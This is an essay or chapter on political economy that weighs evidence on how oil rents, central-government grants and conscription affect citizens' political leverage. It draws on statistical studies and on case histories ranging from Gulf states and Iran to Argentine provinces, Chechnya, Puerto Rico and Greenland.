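Other cases fit poorly with the idea that military service brings the vote. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, so for half a century the farmers' sons who replaced the samurai served without it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although it conscripted nobody. Swiss men had been both serving and voting for more than a century when Swiss women gained the national vote in 1971 without having to serve. Industrial growth also complicates the comparison because it brought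 railways and mass armies at about the same time as cities, trade unions and wider schooling, any of which could have strengthened demands for the vote.

Conscription may therefore have helped some groups win the vote without being necessary or sufficient. Keeping the vote has been easier than winning it. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. But those men still worked and paid taxes, so their governments still had other reasons to listen to them.

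## Comparisons of oil states

Japan's new rulers did not need the samurai, but they still depended on the farmers' land tax. A government with enough oil does not need most people's taxes. It can pay its soldiers and officials from exports that a small workforce produces, then decide how much of the remaining money to give the population. Dozens of countries have had substantial oil income since the 1970s, so researchers can compare them statistically as well as case by case.

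### Rentier state theory

Oil often sells for far more than it costs to produce, and economists call the surplus rent. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in 1970, when he defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition to states where foreigners pay the rent directly to the government and only a few people help to produce it. This covers oil and most mining but excludes farm exports, which employ many people and mostly earn money for private owners.

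Giacomo Luciani distinguished production states, which fund themselves by taxing their own economies, from allocation states, which receive income from abroad and distribute it. A production state has a reason to keep its people productive, and people who pay tax have a reason to ask what they get for it. Both reasons are much weaker in an allocation state. Some writers on AI have borrowed this idea under the name "intelligence curse".

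Ross sorted the arguments about oil and democracy into three effects. In the rentier effect, low taxes weaken the demand for representation, spending on jobs and favours buys support, and a rich government can prevent independent groups from forming or create its own. Once rulers in Kuwait and Qatar had oil, for example, they became less accountable to the merchants. The repression effect is that oil pays for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard. The modernization effect is that oil can make a country rich without the schooling and skilled work that elsewhere gave people the means to organise and bargain.

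The argument about taxes comes mainly from the history of England and France, where kings who wanted money had to deal with parliaments. Ross cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence for it in the Middle East, where heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the revolts had not turned into demands for democracy.

### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, the country's earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, as Beblawi's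 definition would suggest.

The estimated damage was greater in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field producing $10 billion a year. The country would lose 0.93 points if its income per head before the discovery was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

These results came largely from comparing countries, and oil states may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy without oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

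Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight of them and improved in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries, more oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

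Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had improved faster, so comparing oil states only with their own past hides that they fell behind. Second, the data include many decades when governments received little of the oil money, because foreign companies controlled most production in developing countries until a wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

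The timing fits this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 percent a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.7 percent for countries without significant oil and 1.6 percent for those with it. Among the largest producers, it was 0.7 percent.

The size of the effect is less certain. Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 1 point over five years if the change dates from 1980, but by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Even in the affected countries, oil explains only about 3 to 4.5 percent of the variation in scores over time.

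A recent reanalysis supports part of Haber and Menaldo's case. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reliable Panel Regression*, notes that fixed effects can hide a real relationship when a variable changes slowly and the data contain errors, because much of the small change left within each country may be noise. For Haber and Menaldo's measure of how much governments rely on resource revenue, comparing countries with one another gives an estimate of −0.062, while comparing each country with itself over time gives −0.015. Rosenberg calculates that at least 67 percent of the variation within countries is real, so correcting for errors could move the smaller estimate only to about −0.022. Measurement error therefore cannot explain most of the gap. This does not answer Andersen and Ross's argument that the relationship changed around 1980.

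Other studies also disagree:

- Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies. He found a meaningful negative association between oil and democracy overall, which varied considerably by region and institutions.
- *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared 12 countries with statistical estimates of how each would have developed otherwise. Democracy was 8 percent lower on average after the peak of oil discoveries, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, changed little.
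- O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect in 61 oil producers.
- Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei, in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, found that rising oil prices made exporters more democratic. Higher prices also raise incomes, which in Ross's model partly offset the harm from oil.

Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general effect. Their *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) traces the pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), they find that oil no longer appears to prolong dictatorships once they correct for which states survived to enter the data. Several small Gulf monarchies might not exist as separate countries without oil and the foreign protection it attracted. If so, their rulers count as long-lived oil dictators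 partly because oil helped their countries survive.

Guyana is a useful new case because its oil boom has only just begun. ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) expected Guyana to be unusually vulnerable because of its ethnic divisions and frequently disputed elections. In its worst recent crisis, a defeated government refused to leave office for five months in 2020, before most of the oil money arrived. Swenson and Schmoll blame winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy. They may be right about 2020, but Guyana has not had oil revenue long enough to judge how it will affect later governments.

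On balance, oil money has probably helped some existing dictatorships survive since the 1970s. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker.

### What country comparisons cannot separate

Almost all of this research measures oil exports or oil income, which may never reach the population, rather than dependence on transfers. In Ross's figures for the 1990s, fuel exports were worth about 46 percent of the economy in Kuwait and 45 percent in Nigeria. Most Kuwaiti citizens could expect a state job and free health care, while most Nigerians received very little from their government. The regressions treat the two countries' oil dependence as almost identical, so an effect of oil on democracy could arise because governments give people benefits or because oil income lets governments withhold them.

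Oil money also pays for both benefits and police. Ross tried to distinguish the explanations by adding further measures to his model. Including taxes reduced oil's estimated effect by 17 percent, including government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and including military spending reduced it by 6 percent. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Including the number of soldiers made oil's estimated effect slightly larger.

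Geography causes a similar problem. Many of the most oil-dependent countries are neighbours on the Arabian Peninsula, where hereditary monarchs rule and foreign powers have long protected them. When Ross controlled for the region, the estimated effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent but stayed statistically significant. Statistics cannot show how much of the difference is due to the monarchies rather than oil, because oil helped the monarchies last.

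Case histories can at least identify who received money and what happened when governments tried to take it away.

### Neglect and generous provision

Rentier theory supports two predictions about citizens that writers often merge. A ruler who needs nothing from the population can neglect it, while one who fears unrest or wants people's loyalty can provide for them generously but refuse them any say. Both outcomes count as failures of democracy in the statistics, although people are left poor in the first case and can become rich in the second.

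| Country | What citizens receive | Political say |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Little, despite high oil income per head | Almost none; the same president since 1979 |
| Nigeria | Little beyond cheap fuel, until 2023 | Contested but flawed elections |
| Saudi Arabia | State jobs, free schooling and health care | No national elections |
| Kuwait | State jobs, cheap power, housing support | An elected assembly until 2024 |
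| Iran | Cash payments that inflation has eroded | Elections with vetted candidates |
| Venezuela | Irregular boxes of cheap food | Elections, but the government ignored the 2024 result |
| Norway | A large welfare state | Full democracy, established before oil |

Equatorial Guinea is probably the clearest case of an oil state neglecting its people. Oil gave it one of the highest average incomes in Africa, yet about three-quarters of its people were below the national poverty line in 2006. Kuwait and Qatar most clearly provide for their citizens. More than three-quarters of Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, and many of those jobs involve so little work that the salaries resemble transfers.

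The amount of oil per person helps explain why Kuwaitis receive more than Nigerians, who number more than 200 million. It cannot explain Equatorial Guinea, whose small population could have lived well on the revenue. Selectorate theory fits that country better, since its president depends on relatives and security officers whom he can reward directly. Gulf rulers have had more reason to worry about the wider population. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending, much of it on housing, jobs and pay, but offered no national elections. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts such spending when the threat of revolt rises.

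### When governments cut the payments

The Saudi government tried to reduce spending after oil prices fell by more than half from 2014. In September 2016 it cut ministers' salaries by 20 percent and cancelled many bonuses and allowances for ordinary state employees. About two-thirds of employed Saudis worked for the state, and allowances could make up almost a third of their pay. They complained widely on social media. Anonymous activists called for protests on 21 April 2017, but police turned out in large numbers and hardly anyone came. The next day King Salman restored the allowances.

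Officials said that public finances had improved more than expected. That may be true, but the timing suggests that discontent mattered too. If so, Saudis won back their money without a vote, a union or a successful demonstration. However, they gained no power over the government's next decision. In May 2020, when the pandemic had pushed oil prices down again, the government ended a monthly cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals and announced that it would triple value-added tax, from 5 to 15 percent. This time it did not back down, and the tax was still 15 percent in 2025.

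By 2020, the crown prince had jailed rivals, clerics and activists, the pandemic was keeping people at home, and oil prices had visibly collapsed. Any of these could explain why the later cuts lasted. The tax also fits rentier theory poorly, because the government began to tax its citizens heavily without giving them representation.

Jordan fits the theory better. It has little oil but lived largely on foreign aid and money its citizens sent home from the Gulf. Both fell in the 1980s, and Laurie Brand, whom Ross cites, argued that the decline increased pressure for representation. Riots followed a rise in fuel prices in April 1989. King Hussein dismissed his prime minister and in November held the first general election in 22 years. The cut gained Jordanians some political say, which Saudis did not get when they recovered a payment in 2017.

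Nigerians could also withhold labour. In January 2012 their government ended a fuel subsidy, and the price of petrol more than doubled overnight. Unions called a general strike, and oil workers threatened to stop production. Within about two weeks of the price rise, the government restored part of the subsidy. Oil income did not protect the government from the strike, because oil workers could have stopped that income too. A later president abolished the subsidy in 2023, and protests failed to bring it back.

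### How Iran's cash payments lost their value

Iran replaced cheap fuel and bread with cash in December 2010. The government raised prices sharply and paid almost every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. It put the first payments into people's bank accounts before prices rose, which helps explain why there was so little unrest. The money added substantially to the income of poor families with several children.

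The payment was close to a universal basic income, but no rule required the government to raise it with prices. By November 2019 it was worth about $4. Almost everyone still received it, and the government had never needed to announce a cut. The samurai's bonds had also lost much of their value to inflation.

That month the government raised the price of petrol by at least 50 percent overnight, without warning. Protests broke out in about a hundred towns and cities. Security forces shot demonstrators, and the authorities shut down most of the internet for about a week. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths, and Reuters reported that Iranian officials put the number at about 1,500. Within days the government began making extra payments to some 60 million people, as it had promised when it raised the price, but it kept the increase.

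Iran's government has since used payments and force again. In 2022 it ended a subsidized exchange rate for many food imports and gave most people larger cash payments, which inflation also eroded. Tehran's merchants began new protests in December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and the protests spread across the country. In January 2026 the government offered about 80 million people a monthly food credit of 10 million rials, worth about $7. It also crushed the protests. The government counted more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups put the number much higher.

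Iranians have therefore been able to make their rulers offer new payments, but not maintain the payments' value. Iran's protests are also weak evidence on whether generous transfers would keep people quiet, because a payment worth $4 a month gives people little reason to stay at home.

### Food and votes in Venezuela

Venezuela was a democracy for four decades after 1958 while it lived largely on oil, so oil does not rule out democracy, even in a fairly poor country. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, spent heavily on the poor and weakened the courts and the opposition. When oil prices fell in 2014, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, had far less to spend, but by then the courts and the opposition could do much less to restrain him.

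In 2016 Maduro's government began selling boxes of heavily subsidised food through local committees tied to the ruling party. The following year it introduced the "fatherland card", an electronic identity card that people used to receive food and cash bonuses. At the 2018 presidential election, voters could have their cards scanned at ruling-party stands near polling stations, and Maduro promised them a reward. The ballot was secret, but many people feared that the government would know how they had voted and take away their food.

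This is clientelism on a national scale. The food was worth most to people when wages had collapsed and shops were empty, so the government's economic failure gave it more leverage over them. The card let Venezuelan officials single out households, whereas Constantius could punish Constantinople only by cutting everyone's bread.

Venezuelans who depended on government food still used the secret ballot to vote against Maduro in July 2024. Opposition volunteers collected printed tallies from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed their candidate with about two-thirds of the vote. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, and security forces arrested some 2,000 people in the protests that followed. The soldiers and officials under Maduro did not respect the count, and he lost power only in January 2026, when American forces captured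 him.

### How Kuwait's citizens lost their parliament

Kuwaitis had more political say than anyone else in the Gulf. Their National Assembly, first elected in 1963, could question ministers and vote them out. Members often used this power to defend state benefits and resist new taxes. But the emir could close the Assembly, as emirs did from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992.

Kuwait's parliament returned in 1992, after the Iraqi invasion had left the ruling family in need of its citizens' loyalty and unable to take it for granted. Iraq invaded in August 1990 and drove the family into exile. Two months later the family met leading Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia, asked for their support and promised to restore the constitution. The United States, which led the war to free Kuwait, also pressed for elections.

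In May 2024 Sheikh Mishal, Kuwait's emir, dissolved a newly elected Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. No mass protest followed. The Assembly had often been deadlocked with the government, and some Kuwaitis were tired of it. State jobs and most subsidies continued, so people lost their say in government without an immediate loss of income. In 2025 the government passed by decree a borrowing law that Assembly members had blocked for years.

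Kuwait has gone further since then. A law of August 2026 strips naturalised citizens of the right to vote and to stand for parliament, according to the Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). The law also widens the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). Euronews' *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026) reports that the government had already withdrawn citizenship from thousands of people. Many were women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage, and officials promised that they would keep their social benefits. In September 2026 Kuwait's highest court sentenced many members of the dissolved Assembly to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026).

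These women's benefits in Kuwait now depend on officials keeping their promise. Because no elected body can block a cut, everyone else's benefits also depend on officials, though to a lesser degree. The government has not yet tried a large cut, so nobody knows whether citizens could stop one.

### Norway kept taxing its people

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and had extended the vote to all men by 1898 and to women by 1913. Oil companies found its first large field in 1969. Its parties, courts and unions were therefore old and strong before the oil money arrived. Since 1996 the government has put oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under a 2001 rule it normally withdraws only the fund's expected return.

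Norwegians also kept working and paying high taxes. Fuel exports were about 13 percent of the economy in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share. The Norwegian state still needs most of its citizens' work and taxes, and most of them do not depend on transfers. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can control oil wealth, but weak evidence about whether people would keep political leverage if oil funded the state and they depended on the state for their income.

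### Gulf migrants are needed but have no vote

Foreigners do most of the work in the Gulf's richest states. In Qatar they make up more than 90 percent of the labour force. They build the roads, run the power stations and clean the houses, and the economy could not function without them. Yet they cannot vote, and few will ever become citizens.

Emerson's formula explains much of this, because Gulf employers badly need migrants as a group but can replace almost any one of them with another worker from South Asia or Africa. The law also makes it harder for migrants to act together. Under the sponsorship system, known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer, and the state can deport anyone who strikes. Some governments have loosened these rules, but independent unions remain banned or tightly restricted in most of the region.

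Migrants have sometimes won concessions anyway. In July 2008 thousands of Bangladeshi cleaners in Kuwait went on strike over wages their employers had cut or failed to pay. The government set a minimum wage for cleaners on state contracts, but it also deported hundreds of the strikers, who therefore did not benefit from it.

Kuwaiti and Qatari citizens cannot count on essential workers to protect them, as Borretti thought French citizens might, because most of the people who could stop their economies are foreigners with no reason to strike for a citizen's vote. Citizens still staff the ministries and much of the police and army, but they kept working in 2024 when Kuwait's emir closed the Assembly and Qatar's government abolished elections to its legislative council after a referendum.

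## Comparisons of regions that live on money from the centre

Some regions live on money from a richer capital, much as Kuwait lives on oil. Their rulers can prosper from this while their people do badly. A governor with generous national funding can employ most local voters, who may then be afraid to vote against their employer. The people of such a region have little leverage over the governor, even though the region has leverage in the capital.

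A grant is money that a national government gives to a regional one. Unlike a transfer, it doesn't go to individuals. The regional government can use it to pay benefits, hire people, keep local taxes low or enrich the governor's friends, so residents may depend heavily on a grant they don't receive directly.

### Argentina's rentier provinces

Formosa is a poor province on Argentina's border with Paraguay, and the Peronist party has governed it since democracy returned in 1983. Gildo Insfrán became governor in 1995 and won his next five elections with 72 to 76 percent of the vote. *Hybrid Regimes within Democracies* (Carlos Gervasoni, 2018) reports that 54 percent of Formosa's formal workers were on the provincial payroll and another 9 percent worked for its municipalities. Local taxes covered 5 percent of the province's spending, and the national treasury paid for the rest.

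Gervasoni (2023) writes in *Cuatro Décadas de Federalismo y Democracia* that Formosa offers many people stable jobs that require little or no work, so their pay is close to a transfer, like that of many Kuwaiti state employees.

*A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (Gervasoni, 2010) calls provinces that live on money from the centre "rentier" because, like oil states, they receive a large income from elsewhere and hardly tax their own people.

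Every Argentine province holds multiparty elections, so Gervasoni needed ways to distinguish fair contests from unfair ones. His first index uses five facts from the public record: the governing party's shares of the vote for governor, the vote for the legislature, and the legislative seats, whether power changes hands, and whether governors may run again. For the second measure, he interviewed 155 academics and journalists about the years 2003 to 2007, asking, for example, whether there had been fraud and whether the government punished critical journalists. Most of the worst cases are the same on both measures, but the two are only moderately similar overall.

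Gervasoni found that provinces with larger grants were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in development. Gervasoni (2017), *Los Efectos de las Trasferencias Federales sobre la Competitividad Electoral Subnacional*, shows the size of the link more clearly, using 135 elections for governor. Grants averaged 28 percent of the size of a province's economy, with a maximum of 88 percent. When that percentage was 10 points higher, the governing party's share of the vote was about 2 points higher. The model predicts that a governing party will get 46 percent of the vote in Buenos Aires province, where grants equal a tenth of the economy, and 57 percent in Formosa, where they equal almost two-thirds.

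Insfrán's actual results were much higher than 57 percent, so grants explain only part of his dominance. When Gervasoni compared each province only with itself over time, the estimate was larger but much less precise. He had figures on the provinces' economies for only eight years and had to project them to the other years. The evidence for a link is fairly good, but the size of the link is uncertain.

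A governing party can also win by large margins because people like it. Gervasoni acknowledges this, citing the Social Democrats in Sweden and the Liberal Democrats in Japan, but he notes that those countries were doing well, while Formosa has some of the worst social conditions in Argentina. Cassini's review of *Hybrid Regimes within Democracies* also points out that a simplified version of the index, which Gervasoni used to compare countries, rated Mexico's states as more democratic than Canada's provinces. Election results alone can therefore be misleading, and the expert interviews are an important check on them.

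Gervasoni thinks grants weaken democracy mainly through spending. When most families, firms and newspapers live on provincial money, few of them can oppose the governor without risking their income. The government seldom needs violence, because it can stop advertising in a critical newspaper or hint that people who join a protest will lose their jobs. *Consecuencias políticas del federalismo fiscal argentino* (Gervasoni, 2013) reports that politicians and academics in these provinces repeatedly told him it was almost impossible to compete with a government on which everyone depended.

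During the pandemic, Insfrán closed Formosa's borders and kept about 6,000 of its own residents from going home. The province's income did not depend on keeping them satisfied.

### Why small provinces get large grants

The Argentine constitution gives every province three senators. Thirteen provinces with 14 percent of the population therefore hold 54 percent of the Senate, enough to block any law. Small provinces are also overrepresented in the lower house, because a 1983 military government decree guaranteed each province at least five deputies. The 14 smallest provinces, with 18 percent of the population, elect 77 deputies, while Buenos Aires province, with 39 percent, elects 70.

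This makes small provinces cheap allies. Suppose a president offers a province 1,000 pesos per resident for its three senators' votes. At the 2010 census, Tierra del Fuego had about 127,000 people and Buenos Aires province had 15.6 million. The president would pay 127 million pesos for Tierra del Fuego's votes and 15.6 billion for those of Buenos Aires, 123 times as much. Gervasoni cites research by Porto and Sanguinetti showing that national money goes disproportionately to over-represented provinces.

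In 2022 Argentina's national government gave Buenos Aires province 113,000 pesos per resident and six small provinces between 397,000 and 534,000. Gervasoni found almost no correlation between a province's poverty and how much it received per resident. A 1994 constitutional reform required Congress to pass a new law with objective criteria for dividing the money by the end of 1996, but Congress never did.

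The small provinces' political strength mostly benefits their rulers. Ardanaz, Leiras and Tommasi (2013), in *The Politics of Federalism in Argentina and its Implications for Governance*, describe most provinces as dominated by entrenched elites who face limited competition at home but have great influence over national decisions. Two governors of tiny, undemocratic provinces, Carlos Menem of La Rioja and Néstor Kirchner of Santa Cruz, later became president.

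Governors have less leverage when the president can choose how much each province gets. Under Kirchner and his wife and successor, Cristina Fernández, a growing share of the money was discretionary, and several governors from the rival Radical party supported them. The mayor of the city of Buenos Aires, which paid for almost all its spending from its own taxes, was one of the few who consistently opposed them. It therefore matters to governments, as it does to individuals, whether they are entitled to the money or receive it at someone's discretion. After Javier Milei became president in December 2023, he quickly cut most of the discretionary grants, but the shares fixed by law continued.

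Large grants do not always protect a governor. In 2023 voters in San Luis and Santa Cruz removed parties that had won every election for governor since 1983. Tierra del Fuego receives some of the largest grants per head but has often changed its governing party, though grants equal only about 15 percent of its large economy. *Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* offers another explanation, based on how provinces share money with their towns. Where provincial rules give towns more of the grant, mayors have the means to challenge the governor. As the towns' share rises, the governing party's advantage from grants shrinks and eventually disappears.

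### Brazilian towns on either side of a threshold

Argentina's small provinces differ from its large ones in many ways besides their grants, and statistical controls can only partly correct for these differences. Brazil is a better comparison because its rules for funding towns create a natural experiment. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2013) uses this experiment to study how extra money affects local politics.

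The federal government gives every town a grant that rises in steps with its population. This grant is the largest source of income for most towns. A town with fewer than 10,189 people has a coefficient of 0.6, which rises to 0.8 at 10,189 people and to 1.0 at 13,585. Within the same state, a town with a coefficient of 0.8 is due a third more money than one with 0.6.

A town with 10,100 people and one with 10,300 need almost the same number of teachers and nurses, and nothing about local politics should change suddenly at 10,189. If towns just above that threshold have more corruption than towns just below it, the extra money is the likely cause. Researchers call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. They compare many towns near several thresholds, because any two towns may differ by chance. The method fails if mayors can inflate their population figures to get over a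 threshold, since those mayors may also be more corrupt.

Brollo and colleagues found that larger grants to towns increased corruption and lowered the average education of candidates for mayor. They measured corruption using federal audits of towns chosen by public lottery, so the measure did not depend on local complaints.

They explain both results with a model in which voters judge a mayor by the services they see but don't know exactly how much money the mayor had. With a larger budget, a mayor can steal more and still deliver enough to be re-elected. The chance to steal also makes the office more attractive to people who could not earn much elsewhere, so the candidates get worse. Education is only a rough measure of a politician's quality, but the corruption finding doesn't depend on it.

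This is strong evidence that unearned money can make local politicians behave worse. It is weaker evidence about populations that depend on transfers, because the extra money went to town governments and did not necessarily reach residents. The findings also apply most directly to small towns near the thresholds.

Brazilian towns also remain competitive, even though most raise little of their own revenue. Gervasoni and Carvalho (2025), in *Democracia e autoritarismo em níveis local e nacional*, discuss why they differ from Formosa. Gervasoni argues that a town hall's grant is usually small compared with the local economy, so most voters can earn a living without it. In his view, competition depends on how much of the economy the government controls, and a government can rely on grants without controlling much of it. People would then be most at risk of losing political leverage where a government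 that relies on grants also provides nearly all the income.

### Taxes and oil royalties in Colombia

Brazil's thresholds change how much money a town has but not where it comes from. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares Colombian towns' income from property taxes with their income from royalties, which companies that extract oil pay to the government.

Martínez found that extra property tax revenue improved local public services more than extra royalties did. A town that raises more tax may simply be better run, so he used increases in tax revenue that followed updates to the official land register. When officials revalue property, the tax owed on it rises even if the mayor is no more competent.

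He suggests that voters may not know about royalties, or may not care what happens to money that didn't come from them. A property owner whose tax bill has just risen knows that the mayor has more to spend. This fits the idea that taxpayers demand more from their rulers, though taxes and royalties differ in other ways too. Royalties rise and fall with oil prices, which makes it harder to plan a school or hire permanent staff.

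When Colombia later spread its royalties more widely, towns that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to cover the loss. Towns that gained royalties collected less tax, and their total income did not change. Oil money had thus replaced some local taxation. The redistributed royalties still seem to have improved household incomes, health and education, so people can benefit from money they did not pay in taxes, even if it gives them less leverage over the mayor.

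### Chechnya

Chechnya, a republic of about 1.5 million people in southern Russia, declared independence in 1991. Russia fought two wars to keep it, the first from 1994 to 1996 and the second from 1999. It then handed power to Akhmat Kadyrov, a Muslim leader who had left the separatists. A bomb killed him in 2004, and his son Ramzan became head of the republic in 2007.

Roughly four-fifths of Chechnya's budget comes from Moscow. Kadyrov has used the money to rebuild the capital, reward allies and maintain thousands of armed men loyal to him. In return, he has suppressed the insurgency and sent men to fight in Ukraine. Moscow has in effect bought off the people best able to organise a revolt. It cannot easily replace Kadyrov, because his men might not obey anyone else and a third war would cost far more than the grants.

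Ordinary Chechens have gained very little political say from the money Moscow sends. Official results gave Kadyrov 99.7 percent of the vote in 2021. His forces have kidnapped and tortured critics and burned the homes of suspected rebels' families. Public employees reportedly have to give part of their wages to a foundation named after his father, so some of the money Moscow sends for wages ends up under the family's control. In 2025 he made his 17-year-old son Adam secretary of the republic's security council. By early 2026 there were persistent reports that Kadyrov was seriously ill, but voters had no real say in who might succeed him.

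### Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico has been under American rule since 1898, and its people have been United States citizens since 1917. Residents cannot vote for president, and the one member they elect to the House of Representatives cannot vote on the final passage of bills. Most pay no federal income tax on what they earn on the island, though they pay the payroll taxes that finance Social Security pensions.

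Congress treats these pensions the same on the island as in the states, but it gives Puerto Ricans less need-based aid. Food aid in the states is an entitlement that grows with the number of poor people, while Puerto Rico has received a capped grant since 1982. Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to poor people who are old or disabled, isn't available on the island.

José Luis Vaello Madero received Supplemental Security Income in New York and kept collecting it after he moved to Puerto Rico in 2013. The government sued him to recover more than $28,000. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that Congress could exclude residents of Puerto Rico from the program, and accepted their exemption from most federal taxes as one reason for doing so.

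By 2016 Puerto Rico's government and its agencies owed bondholders more than $70 billion. Congress created an oversight board with power to overrule the island's elected government on budgets. The president appoints the board's seven voting members, and Puerto Ricans have no vote on who joins or leaves. President Trump dismissed most of the members in August 2025, and some of them sued to keep their seats. The board was still in place in 2026.

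They have still won some important fights. In July 2019 huge protests forced Governor Ricardo Rosselló to resign after journalists published offensive messages between him and his aides. The board also wanted to cut the larger pensions of retired public employees by up to 8.5 percent. But its plan to settle the debt required the island's elected legislature to authorise new bonds, and in 2021 the legislature agreed only on condition that monthly pensions were not cut. The board needed the bonds, so it dropped the pension cuts.

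### Greenland

Greenland has about 57,000 people and belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. Denmark gives Greenland's government a block grant of more than 4 billion kroner a year, or over $10,000 per resident. The grant pays for about half of Greenland's public spending.

Greenlanders have a lot of political say despite this dependence. They have had their own parliament since 1979 and left the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in 1985, although Denmark stayed in. The Self-Government Act of 2009 recognises them as a people with the right to decide on independence, subject to the Danish parliament's consent. It also fixes the grant in law and raises it with wages and prices. In March 2025 voters replaced the largest party in the governing coalition.

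The block grant equals about a fifth of Greenland's economy, which is below the average for Argentine provinces. Greenlanders also pay income tax at more than 40 percent, and fishing brings in most export earnings. If Gervasoni's argument is right, Greenland should therefore be more democratic than Formosa, even though both governments rely on money from elsewhere.

Greenland's location gives it further leverage. It lies between North America and the Arctic, has an American military base and contains large mineral deposits. President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own it. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed him, then withdrew the threat within days.

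Danish governments became more attentive to Greenland under this pressure. In September 2025 Denmark promised an extra 1.6 billion kroner over four years. It also apologised to Greenlandic women and girls whom doctors had fitted with contraceptive devices without their consent, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. American interest was not the only reason, since Greenlanders had demanded an apology for years, but it gave Denmark much more to lose by ignoring them.

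### What gives a region and its people leverage

| Region | Votes in the capital | What the centre wants from it | Who controls most of the money | Can residents remove their rulers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formosa | 3 of 72 senators | Votes in Congress | The governor | They have not done so since 1983 |
| Chechnya | Some, but the ruler controls them | Peace and soldiers | The ruler | No |
| Puerto Rico | None on final laws | Little it does not already have | Congress, the board and the elected government | Yes, but not the board |
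| Greenland | 2 of 179 members of parliament | To keep the territory | The elected government | Yes |

Votes in the national parliament help a region get money. Even two seats can be valuable. In 2022, Greenland's members helped give Denmark's left-wing parties a majority of one. Puerto Rico has no votes in Congress, which has repeatedly given the island's residents less than people in the states. But Formosa's senators have done little to protect its residents from the governor, because the governor's party chooses the candidates.

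A threat to secede works only if the central government wants to keep the region. Russia fought two wars over Chechnya, and Denmark clearly wants to keep Greenland. The United States would probably lose much less if Puerto Rico left, and only about 12 percent of voters there chose independence in a 2024 referendum. The kind of threat also affects who benefits. Chechnya's threat depends on armed men, so Moscow pays their commander. Greenland could secede only after a referendum, so Denmark has to persuade ordinary voters.

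Location can put people in danger as well as give them leverage. Gold in the Black Hills made the Lakota's land valuable and led the United States to take it. Greenlanders are safer as long as Denmark and its allies respect their right to refuse. Puerto Rico also has military value, and American forces returned to a former naval base there in 2025 for operations near Venezuela. But the United States already owns the island and no other country is trying to acquire it, so its location gives residents little leverage.

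Regional rulers have less control over their voters when money reaches towns or individuals under national law. A governor can punish a critic by taking away a provincial job, but Puerto Rico's governor cannot stop a resident's Social Security pension. People then depend more directly on the national government, which can change the law, as Congress did with Puerto Rico's food aid.

### Protection from outside the region

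People in an undemocratic region can sometimes get help from the national government. In 1990 a teenager named María Soledad Morales was murdered in the Argentine province of Catamarca, and the provincial government appeared to be protecting the killers. After months of demonstrations, President Menem removed the governor. Argentina's Supreme Court stopped the governor of Santiago del Estero from seeking re-election in 2013 and the governor of La Rioja in 2019, and in 2024 it struck down Formosa's rule allowing unlimited terms.

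Such help is unreliable. Argentine presidents took over provincial governments only six times in forty years, usually after a scandal or mass protest. They often preferred to stay on good terms with governors whose votes they needed. In the United States, eleven southern states kept racist laws until the 1960s, partly because their long-serving members of Congress blocked reform.

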